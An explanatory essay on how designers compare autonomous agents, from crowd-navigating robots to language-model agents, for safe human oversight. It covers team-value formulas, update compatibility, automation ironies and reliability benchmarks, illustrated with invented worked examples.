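# How designers choose which autonomous agent is safe for people to work with and oversee

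## Choosing among candidate agents: the problem and its terms

An autonomous agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and takes a series of actions towards a goal with some independence from people. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, and language-model programs that book flights or edit code. Anyone who wants to use such an agent among people usually has several candidates, either rival products or versions of one product, and must work out which of them people can safely work with and oversee.

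*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) describes a simulated robot that must cross a crowd of ten people and reach a spot on the far side without touching anyone. Its developers must choose one of three versions of its control software, saved after 5 million, 7.4 million and 12 million steps of training. The three versions earned average scores of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5 per run.

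The choice looks trivial given those averages because Du and colleagues deliberately built in the ranking to test whether people could spot the better robot by watching (most could, with well-chosen clips). The designer, meaning whoever decides which agent goes out and in what form, seldom has a ranking to start from. That person may be a developer, a firm that builds the agent into a larger product, or a buyer. Du and colleagues write that to deploy the appropriate agent, and so get safe and successful interaction with people, designers need methods for understanding how agents behave and for finding each one's limitations compared with the others. They add that the job gets harder as agents improve. Two good robots do the same thing in most situations, so someone has to look for the rare situations where they differ.

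### States, rewards and what an average hides

*Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents the crowd robot, which illustrates the basic terms. A *state* is the information the software uses at one moment: the robot's position, velocity, goal, top speed, heading and size, plus each person's position. An *action* is a desired velocity. The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule the robot uses to pick an action $a$ in each state $s$. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, which ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits someone or runs out of time.

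After every step the robot receives a *reward*, a number that the developers define:

$$
r = \begin{cases}
-20 & \text{if it hits a person} \\
2.5\,(d - 0.25) & \text{if the nearest person is } d < 0.25 \text{ metres away} \\
10 & \text{if it reaches the goal} \\
2 \times (\text{metres of progress towards the goal}) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over millions of steps of trial and error to raise the expected *return*, $R_t = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$. The return is the sum of all later rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that can make distant rewards count for less. The expected return from a state is that state's value, $V(s)$. A *Q-value*, $Q(s,a)$, is an agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The crowd robot learns $V$ and has no Q-values, but many other agents have them, and several methods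 for showing people how agents behave depend on them.

Neither number lets a designer compare agents directly. Q-values are an agent's own estimates of its future reward, so a higher value doesn't show that the agent is better. They also depend on the training algorithm and the reward function, and Amitai and Amir (2021) point out in *I Don't Think So* that two agents' Q-values may not share a scale.

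Average rewards share a common scale when the candidates share a reward function, but they can still hide what matters most for safety. Suppose the robot starts 6 metres from its goal. Under the reward above, a clean crossing earns about 22 points (12 for progress and 10 for arriving). A collision halfway leaves it with 6 − 20 = −14, and a robot that stops halfway and stays there earns 6. Consider two hypothetical versions of the robot. One crosses cleanly two times in three and hits a person the third time, which averages 10 points. The other crosses cleanly one time in four, stalls halfway the other three and never touches anyone, which also averages 10.

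Liu and colleagues avoid the trap by counting successes, collisions and timeouts separately, over 500 fresh test cases in each of six settings. They count timeouts because older planners suffer from what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, in which the planner rates every path through a dense crowd as unsafe and the robot stops, although a usable path generally exists. A stopped robot is a nuisance in a wide lobby but a hazard in front of a fire exit.

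### Limitations, and why a list of them does not settle the choice

A capability is something an agent can do in a given kind of situation, and a limitation is a kind of situation in which it fails or behaves unsafely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. Their simulated people reacted to one another but ignored the robot. They chose this design because the robot might otherwise have learned to push through and make people give way, but it makes it hard to judge how the robot would behave among people who do react. On the physical robot, noise in the detected positions of people made it behave differently from the simulation. Each trained network also assumes a fixed number of people, while the number in a real crowd varies.

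Even with a complete and honest list like this one for every candidate, a designer still needs to know their *relative capability* to choose between them, meaning how one candidate's performance compares with another's in the same situations. Which candidate performs better can change from one situation to the next. Liu and colleagues tested their robot against rivals including Relational Graph Learning, a planner that predicts where people will walk. In a crowd of 10, the planner's successful crossings took 13.2 seconds on average, and their robot's took 13.5. In a crowd of 20, their robot was faster, at 15.5 seconds against 16.4. These averages make the planner look better than it was, because they leave out failed runs and the planner often ran out of time in these crowds.

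Watching each candidate separately runs into the same difficulty. Amitai and Amir consider a designer who sees a separate set of clips for each agent, with software selecting the moments that are important according to the agent's own Q-values. The clips may well show two competent agents making the same moves at the same moments, so the agents look identical even if they differ throughout the rest of the task. If the clips show different moments, the designer never learns what the other agent would have done there.

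Finding a difference between two agents does not tell the designer which is better. One car may keep a long gap and another may change lanes to save time because their developers rewarded different things, or because one of them drives badly. To distinguish these causes, *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) proposes letting each agent continue alone for some steps from the state where their choices differ, then comparing how highly each rates the state it reaches. If one rating is much higher than the other, the likely cause is a difference in ability. Otherwise the agents may have different priorities, and the designer has to decide which to prefer. Amitai and Amir give the example of car buyers, some of whom want safety above almost everything while others would give up a little safety to go faster. That tradeoff also affects pedestrians,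 who are not the ones buying the car.

### Who needs to know what

Besides the designer, three kinds of people have a stake in the choice. The *overseer* watches, approves, corrects or stops the agent while it runs. The *user* gives it tasks or relies on its results. The *bystander* happens to be nearby. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. Their scheme has six roles, including auditors and the people whose data trained the system. One person can fill several roles, as when a driver with a route-planning app operates it, makes the decision and is affected by the result. People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. For example, a lender may not want loan applicants to understand its scoring model well enough to game it.

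An overseer's main problem is knowing when to step in. Scholtz (2002), in *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*, compares the supervisor of a driving robot to a driving coach who is not in the car with the student. The supervisor has to perceive what is around the vehicle, understand what it means for the task and predict what comes next. Scholtz proposes to test this by freezing a simulation, blanking the screen and asking the supervisor questions about the scene. How an agent fails therefore matters to a designer as well as how often. An overseer has a chance to step in if a failure builds up over ten seconds on a clear display, but may not if it is sudden.

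Users need to know roughly what to hand over to an agent. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists examples of what they should be able to find out about a language-model agent: what information it can access, whether it can make permanent changes, and whether they can interrupt it without side effects. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends briefing users on an agent's purpose, capabilities and limitations before they first use it, so that they trust it neither too much nor too little.

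Bystanders get no briefing and have no display. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of robots in city streets, describes them as people with no prior intention to engage with the robot. Scholtz says they still need some model of how it behaves because they share its space. They will mostly form that model by looking at the robot. They also do things that testers did not plan for. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites early observations of children who discovered they could play with a robot's sensors and got in its way by doing so.

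The designer has to know enough about every candidate to answer for all of these people. That would be hard even for an expert, and many designers are buyers with no background in robotics or machine learning. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, complained that robotics experts had built most of the ways of interacting with robots for other robotics experts.

### Choosing a configuration

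The designer picks a *configuration*, which consists of the model and its tools, permissions, approval steps and interface. A language model with read access to a calendar can cause someone to miss a meeting, but the same model with the right to run code on someone's computer can corrupt files or overwrite family photos, as Bansal and colleagues warn. It also matters which software chooses the next action or assigns subtasks among several agents. Bansal and colleagues note that the same agent can take different sequences of actions on different runs, even when its developers have turned off the randomness in the model, because the environment changes as the agent acts on it.

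In *ADEPTS*, a framework for agent design from Meta, D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) separate the permissions that a user grants from the constraints that the designer enforces, for instance by limiting which actions are available to the agent. They expect trade-offs, since stronger safety guarantees may make an agent less capable. So the designer should compare the same model under tight and loose constraints as two separate candidates.

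Configuration matters just as much for robots. Liu and colleagues measured their robot's success and collision rates in simulation with fields of view of 90, 180 and 360 degrees. The physical robot detected people with a camera that covered about 69 degrees. It reached its goals in their demonstration, but the success and collision rates were all measured with wider fields of view.

### Explaining one action or the whole policy

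Researchers explain such agents in two main ways. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reviews more than 250 papers, calls an explanation *local* if it accounts for an agent's choice of action and *global* if it describes the agent's whole policy. For the crowd robot, a local explanation might highlight the two people who made it swerve left at a certain moment. A global explanation would show that it tends to go round groups and slows down when people close in from both sides.

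Choosing between candidates calls mainly for global explanation, because the designer decides once, in advance, about thousands of situations that have not happened yet. A strategy such as going round a group also takes many connected decisions, and Du and colleagues observe that explaining any single decision can miss the strategy. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes, in describing its experiments, that a local explanation applies to a specific state, so somebody must first choose which states to explain. Making that choice is most of the difficulty for a designer with little time.

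Local explanation is most useful when there is a particular action to explain. It can help an investigator after a collision, an overseer who has just watched the robot do something odd, or a designer who has found a point where two candidates act differently and wants to know why one waited while the other went ahead. *TREX* (2026) describes counterfactual methods of this kind, which model alternative scenarios to show why the agent took one action rather than another.

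The designer can read the policy directly if the developers built it as a decision tree or a short program. High-performing agents tend to be large neural networks that nobody can read that way, so most global methods show behaviour instead. A *behaviour summary* is a small set of trajectories chosen to show how an agent acts in general, and a *contrastive summary* shows where two agents act differently in the same situation. The examples must be chosen well because people will watch only a limited amount. Du and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a straight, empty road. Viewers could watch an hour of that footage and learn almost nothing about what the car does in an emergency.

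### Where the information comes from

Test scores are the easiest evidence to compare, provided the candidates took the same test in the configuration the designer plans to deploy. But they measure only what the test covers. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that human maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that pass a standard coding benchmark. Clips and demonstrations show behavior that an average score hides, such as hesitating or passing close to people, though the designer sees only the situations that someone selected.

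Trials with people test the human part of the system as well as the agent. Scholtz recommends checking separately whether people have the information they need and whether the interaction goes well, because a person can have that information and still fail, or succeed without understanding much. Such trials are slower and usually small. She suggests five to eight participants from each class of user.

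Documents require only reading time from the designer, but they can be long. Developers publish model cards, which are meant to be short statements of a model's purpose, training and test results, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the one for GPT-4 runs to more than 60 pages. They also report that people who lack clear information try the system out informally and may form a wrong picture of it. Records of use, such as incident reports and operating logs, are the only source that covers a deployed configuration among real bystanders. These records exist only for agents already in use around people, so the newest candidate will have the fewest records.

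## Theory: why the most capable agent may not suit an overseer

Most test scores measure how well an agent works alone. An overseer can accept the agent's output or step in, so the result depends only partly on the agent's own performance. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that designers should maximise the value that the person and the system produce together, and the most accurate system may not be the one that does this.

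### The joint value of a person and an agent

Bansal and colleagues model a simple kind of teamwork. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) recommends a decision, and a person either accepts it or ignores it and solves the task unaided. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $\beta$. Solving the task costs the person a further $\lambda$ in time and effort, while accepting costs nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the recommendation is right and $a$ the probability that the person would get the task right. Accepting is then worth $p - (1-p)\beta$ on average, and solving is worth $a - (1-a)\beta - \lambda$. Accepting is at least as good when

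$$
p \ge c, \qquad c = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}
$$

and the team's expected value on the task is

$$
V = \begin{cases}
(1+\beta)\,p - \beta & \text{if } p \ge c \text{ (the person accepts)} \\
(1+\beta)\,a - \beta - \lambda & \text{if } p < c \text{ (the person solves the task)}
\end{cases}
$$

The classifier's accuracy $p$ appears only in the top line. If the person will redo the task anyway, it doesn't matter how close the recommendation was to being right. A developer can therefore improve the overall result by giving up some accuracy on doubtful cases to get more cases over the threshold.

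The formula makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the person is equally accurate on every task, always chooses the option with the higher expected value, and takes the classifier's stated confidence at face value. The classifier must therefore be right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. The formula also assumes that a mistake loses at least as much as a right answer gains. The model leaves out people who only partly believe a recommendation and reconsider the problem themselves. It also covers one decision at a time, whereas an agent takes a series of actions, some of which can't be undone, as when a robot hits someone during a crossing.

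This invented example shows how large the effect can be. An agent does 100 tasks, earning 1 point for each right result and losing 5 for each uncaught error. The overseer can check any task, and each check deducts 0.3 points and corrects any error. Agent A gets 90 tasks right, and its 10 errors follow no pattern. Agent B gets 85 right, but its 15 errors all fall among 20 tasks that the overseer can recognise in advance, such as bookings that involve two currencies.

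Without checks, A scores 90 − 10 × 5 = 40 and B scores 85 − 15 × 5 = 10. With checks, the overseer has to look at all 100 of A's tasks, because any of them could be wrong. That gives 100 − 100 × 0.3 = 70. For B, the overseer checks only the 20 weak tasks, which gives 100 − 20 × 0.3 = 94.

The threshold leads to the same decisions. With $\beta = 5$, $\lambda = 0.3$ and a perfect overseer ($a = 1$), $c$ is 0.95. A has a 90% chance of being right on each task, which is just too low to accept. B is certain to be right on 80 tasks and has a 25% chance on the other 20, so the overseer accepts only the 80.

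If the overseer cannot recognise B's weak tasks, each task has an 85% chance of being right and all 100 need a check. B then scores 70, the same as A, so its 24-point advantage depends entirely on the overseer knowing which tasks B is weak at.

If a check catches only 80% of errors, A leaves 2 uncaught and scores 98 − 10 − 30 = 58, while B leaves 3 uncaught and scores 97 − 15 − 6 = 76. If the overseer can't tell which tasks B is weak at, B's score drops to 52 and A becomes the better choice.

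| Invented example | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 40 | 10 |
| Checks catch every error; B's weak tasks recognisable | 70 | 94 |
| Checks catch every error; B's weak tasks not recognisable | 70 | 70 |
| Checks catch 80% of errors; B's weak tasks recognisable | 58 | 76 |
| Checks catch 80% of errors; B's weak tasks not recognisable | 58 | 52 |

An imperfect check is more realistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that were not designed to expose them. B still remains the better choice as long as checks catch more than 40% of errors. Below that, the designer would do better to run A with no checks.

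Whether an overseer can recognise weak tasks depends partly on the agent. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *error boundary* for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. People can learn the boundary more easily if a short rule describes it, such as "wrong for young patients with low blood pressure", and if the rule separates errors from successes cleanly. B's rule is short but slightly noisy, since B succeeds on 5 of its 20 weak tasks. The overseer must also be able to see the features the rule uses. If a medical system's errors depend on trends in test results that the doctor never looks at, they will seem random to her even if they follow a strict pattern.

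Developers can help overseers learn where an agent succeeds and where it fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers use what they learned in testing to tell users how a system performs on particular subgroups of cases.

### Real cases

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that closely resembles the invented example. The study ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases, which ask questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An oversight rule determined which verdicts went to a clinician for review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A buyer who went by accuracy would have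 slightly preferred GPT-5.4, which needed about a third more human review. The study covers one kind of task and one family of oversight rules, so the gap could be different elsewhere.

The results in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* are more mixed. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise expected team value directly, using two synthetic datasets and four real ones on lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths. On hospital deaths, their linear classifier lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, while expected team value rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But when they scored decisions by whether they were actually right or wrong, the average payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

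The two measures can diverge because expected value depends on the probabilities the classifier reports. It can rise when the classifier becomes more confident about answers it already had right, which changes no decision. The mismatch persisted in simplified versions where the researchers could search all possible classifiers, so poor optimisation doesn't fully explain it. They simulated the person throughout. The argument that accuracy is the wrong target seems sound within these limits, but their method of training for the right one often produced no actual gains.

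Some systems aren't worth overseeing because the person would do better alone. On the credit-risk data, the most accurate linear classifier was right 73% of the time, but the team's expected value was 0.487, compared with 0.5 for a perfect person working alone. On most of the datasets, the gains from training for teamwork shrank as the penalty for mistakes, $\beta$, increased, because a higher $\beta$ raises the threshold for accepting a recommendation and fewer recommendations meet it.

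### Updates that break what the overseer has learned

An update that makes an agent more accurate can also make an overseer's knowledge of where it fails out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version with 98% accuracy that makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor has no reason to start checking its predictions for them.

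Their *compatibility score* is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$
C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}
$$

Suppose the old version is right on 85 tasks out of 100, the new one is right on 90, and both are right on 77. Compatibility is 77/85, or about 0.91. The new version fixes 13 old errors, but 8 of its 10 errors are on tasks that the old version got right.

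An update that scores 0.91 can still do a lot of damage. Suppose the old version is Agent B from the invented example, and the 8 new errors all fall outside the 20 tasks that the overseer checks. If she keeps checking only those 20 tasks, and does so perfectly, the team scores 92 − 40 − 6 = 46, down from 94, even though the agent's accuracy has risen by five points. If someone warns her that errors can now occur in any task, she can check them all and bring the score back up to 70.

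Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training does not ensure that an updated model stays compatible with the old one. They trained classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and got compatibility scores between 0.40 and 0.76. The lowest score came from a model that predicted hospital deaths, even though retraining had made it clearly better at ranking patients by risk. In their trials with online workers, a more accurate but incompatible update lowered the human-AI team's score.

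As a remedy, they add a penalty to the training objective for every error on a case that the old version got right. A larger penalty increases compatibility but eventually reduces accuracy, though developers can often get the first improvements with little loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, and the gains vary widely between them.

The score treats every case as equally important, so it is a poor measure of safety by itself. An update that removes one rare fatal error and adds several trivial ones would lower the score but still be worth installing. A designer can still use the score to estimate how much retraining overseers will need, even when the replacement is a rival product, because people will bring their old habits to it.

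### Dividing the work between people and machines

An older form of this choice is *function allocation*, in which engineers decide which parts of a job go to a person and which to a machine. A well-known approach uses the Fitts list, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, which sets out what people and machines each do better. The designer gives each task to whichever is better at it.

*Levels of automation* describe degrees between manual control and full autonomy. On a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank, the machine gives no help at level 1, acts if the person approves at level 5, and acts while ignoring the person at level 10. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) consider which functions to automate, and how far, separately for four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying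 it out. For example, a travel-booking agent could search freely and recommend one flight, but wait for approval before it pays. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effects on the person, such as mental workload and loss of skill, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

The right level of oversight depends on the agent. In the invented example, B can run without approval on 80 of the 100 tasks, while A needs a check on all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends letting the level change over time. Developers would use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, and deployers would match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

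Critics of a single scale of automation object that it implies people lose control with each step up, but a car that brakes automatically in an emergency can leave its driver in full control the rest of the time. How well these models predict behaviour outside the laboratory is also in doubt. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with a critic that such models may not describe what those operators do.

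### Bainbridge's objection

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the Fitts list was no longer sufficient because it ignores how people and machines affect each other. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over. A more reliable machine gives the operator less practice, so the operator is less ready when it fails.

Her examples come from industrial plants and aircraft. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to make corrections. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for its state, while someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act without that knowledge. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than normal operation.

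Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If a company installed the machine because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how a human could judge the machine's decisions.

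Recent work puts the loss of skill into a formula. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a result from Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*. Suppose people gain skill at rate $\varphi$ from working on cases where the machine fails, and lose it at rate $\gamma$ on cases they leave to the machine. If the machine fails on a share $f$ of cases, people must work on at least this share of all cases to keep their skill constant:

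$$
h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi f + \gamma}
$$

With $\varphi = \gamma$, people have to work on 91% of cases when the machine fails 10% of the time, and on 99% when it fails 1% of the time. These figures are so high because the formula assumes that people learn nothing from cases the machine gets right. If checking a correct result taught them as much as a failure does, they would need to work on 50% of cases whatever the failure rate.

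An agent's reliability can also weaken an overseer's motivation to check its work. Suppose a firm pays overseers a bonus for each error they catch, and each check takes effort they value at 0.3. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least 3 if one output in 10 is wrong, and at least 300 if one in 1,000 is wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, the "human-AI contracting paradox". Athey, Bryan and Gans show in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an organisation that wants human effort may even choose to invest less in the AI's reliability.

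Language-model agents can overload people as well as leave them idle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve so many requests that they stop paying attention, and agents that produce plans and tool calls faster than anyone can review them.

### Replies to the objection

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly during each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended training in general strategies. She opposed making the machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues add staff rotation, training to recognise fatigue, and interfaces that deliberately slow people down at important moments. All of this costs money, and Bainbridge observed that the most successful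 automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

A more reliable agent can also be safer overall despite a less capable overseer. In another invented case, an agent fails 10 times in 1,000 tasks and its overseer misses 20% of the failures, so 2 get through. A better agent fails only twice, but its overseer is out of practice and misses 80%, so 1.6 get through and the upgrade is still worthwhile. If the better agent failed 4 times, 3.2 would get through, which is more than before the upgrade. Bainbridge's argument therefore counts against a more reliable agent only when the overseer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

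Designers can also stop relying on overseers to watch constantly. Singh and colleagues cite Waymo's cars, which carry passengers without a driver and call a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous. This works for problems the car can detect. For tasks on which the AI's reliability is unknown, *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) offers an algorithm that learns where scarce human checks are most useful.

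Agent B does fairly well by this standard. Its overseer gets regular practice, finding 15 errors in 20 tasks, whereas A's overseer finds 10 in 100. But nobody looks at B's other 80 tasks, so errors could begin to appear there unnoticed. Bansal and colleagues say that, for this reason, their own assumption that people accept every confident recommendation can be dangerous in real settings. In the invented example, checking 8 of those 80 tasks at random would mean losing 2.4 points, which seems reasonable in return for some warning.

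Some of Bainbridge's advice amounts to choosing a less capable machine. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. She also argued that if a person has to follow the details of a machine's decisions, the machine should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient.

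### Safety as a minimum or as a trade-off

The joint-value formula allows right results to offset any error. In the invented example, five right results offset one uncaught error, whatever the error is. That is sensible for a misfiled invoice, but few people would accept it for a robot that knocks over a pedestrian.

The alternative is to set a safety limit first and then choose the best configuration within it. Chatrath and colleagues build their evaluation method, READY, in this way. For each agent they look for the oversight rule $o$ that minimises the operating cost $C(o)$, subject to

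$$
R(o) \ge Y \quad \text{and, optionally,} \quad \text{risk}(o) \le B
$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the agent and its human reviewers together, $Y$ is the required reliability and $B$ is a limit on risk. If no rule satisfies the requirements, the agent doesn't qualify. Otherwise they freeze the chosen rule and test it on fresh cases. Bainbridge took a similar line on failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers cannot provide a reliable automatic response and the costs of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

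A limit on uncaught errors can reverse the choice between agents. When checks caught 80% of errors in the invented example, B scored 76 and A scored 58, but B left 3 errors uncaught and A left 2. A designer who allows at most 2 would have to choose A, and one who allows at most 1 could choose neither. A second, independent check on B's 20 weak tasks would cut its uncaught errors to 0.6 on average and raise its score to 84.4. A second check would also bring A within the limit of 1, but lower its score to 37.6. These second-check results hold only if the second reviewer doesn't overlook the same errors as the first.

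The case for a minimum is strongest when the harm is irreversible or falls on people who had no say in the choice, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car. A minimum is also useful when nobody can confidently estimate how much harm a failure would do. Bansal and colleagues warn that a designer who underestimates the harm from mistakes can optimise correctly and still end up with very harmful ones. Trading makes more sense when errors are small and easily undone, and the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit. For example, someone with a calendar assistant may not mind an occasional double booking.

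READY allows a separate limit on the worst outcomes because an average success rate can hide them. A robot that freezes would pass a limit on collisions alone, so the designer also needs to require a minimum level of useful work.

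## Benchmark tests: measuring what each agent can and cannot do

A safety limit is useful only if the designer can find out which candidates meet it. Designers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Most agent benchmarks produce one main score, the share of tasks the agent completed.

Suppose Agent C and Agent D each attempt ten tasks five times, and each succeeds in 40 of its 50 runs, a score of 80%. C completes eight tasks every time and fails the other two every time. D fails each of the ten tasks once. A designer can work around C's failures by giving those two tasks to a person, but D could fail any task, including one it has completed before.

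### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring such differences directly. It takes its categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where acceptable average performance is not enough to certify a machine.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result |
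| | Action mix | Whether they use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether time and cost stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Success when data fields have new names or a new order |
| | Prompt | Success when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
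| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they happen |

Outcome consistency comes from the success rate on each task. If an agent succeeds in a share $p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

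$$
C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2
$$

The variance of a yes-or-no result is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Agent C therefore scores 1, and Agent D scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

If D keeps succeeding 80% of the time, it has a 33% chance of completing a given task five times in a row and a 99.97% chance of completing it at least once in five attempts. C scores 80% on both measures. A developer who reports the best of five attempts can therefore make D look almost perfect.

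An agent that fails everything scores 1 on this metric, so the score means little without the success rate. Agents also look steadier than they are when each task is run only a few times. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it will average 0.2. An agent with 95% overall success can't have a true score below 0.81, so the metric separates agents best when their success rates are near 50%.

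Each robustness metric is a ratio: the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, with a cap at 1. For predictability, Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score. If $c$ is the agent's stated confidence on a task, from 0 to 1, and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the two:

$$
P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \text{average of } (y - c)^2
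$$

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks scores 0.80 if it always reports 100% confidence, and 0.84 if it always reports 80%. Always reporting 80% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help an overseer decide which results to check. If the agent instead reports 95% on the tasks it gets right and 20% on those it gets wrong, it scores 0.99, and the overseer can limit checks to the low-confidence results.

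The safety score multiplies how often the agent breaks a rule by how much harm the violations do:

$$
R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]
$$

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. Low-, medium- and high-severity violations count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so if safety made up a quarter of the overall score, one high-severity violation in 100 tasks would lower an agent's score by only 0.0025. The researchers instead treat any drop in safety as a breach of a hard limit, much as READY, the clinical evaluation method, sets a separate limit on risk.

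The safety score is also an average, so it has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that does severe harm in 1% of tasks and an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks both score 0.99. Designers should look at compliance and severity separately, then read the logs of the worst cases.

### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that must browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, then faced five rewordings of each instruction, altered data formats, and tool faults with a probability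 of 20%.

Accuracy rose substantially over those two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and doesn't always pick the same one.

Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The order can matter a lot to an overseer, who may assume the agent checks a customer's identity before it pays a refund. Most models handled tool failures well, yet many did worse when someone reworded the request. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation throughout.

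The overall score probably understates progress a little. Most models were already near the maximum on faults and altered data formats, so two of the three robustness metrics had almost no room to rise. Consistency had plenty of room, so the same explanation doesn't apply to it. The study used only two benchmarks, ran each with one set of surrounding software, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. Rabanser and colleagues also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may have made agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The results are good evidence that a designer can't infer reliability from accuracy, but weaker evidence of how reliable any particular agent will be at some other job.

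### How many runs a comparison needs

Good agents are expensive to tell apart. Suppose one candidate succeeds on 95% of tasks and another on 97%. The better one fails 40% less often, which matters to whoever has to clean up after it. By the usual standards, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of runs for each agent is then about

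$$
n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0766}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}500
$$

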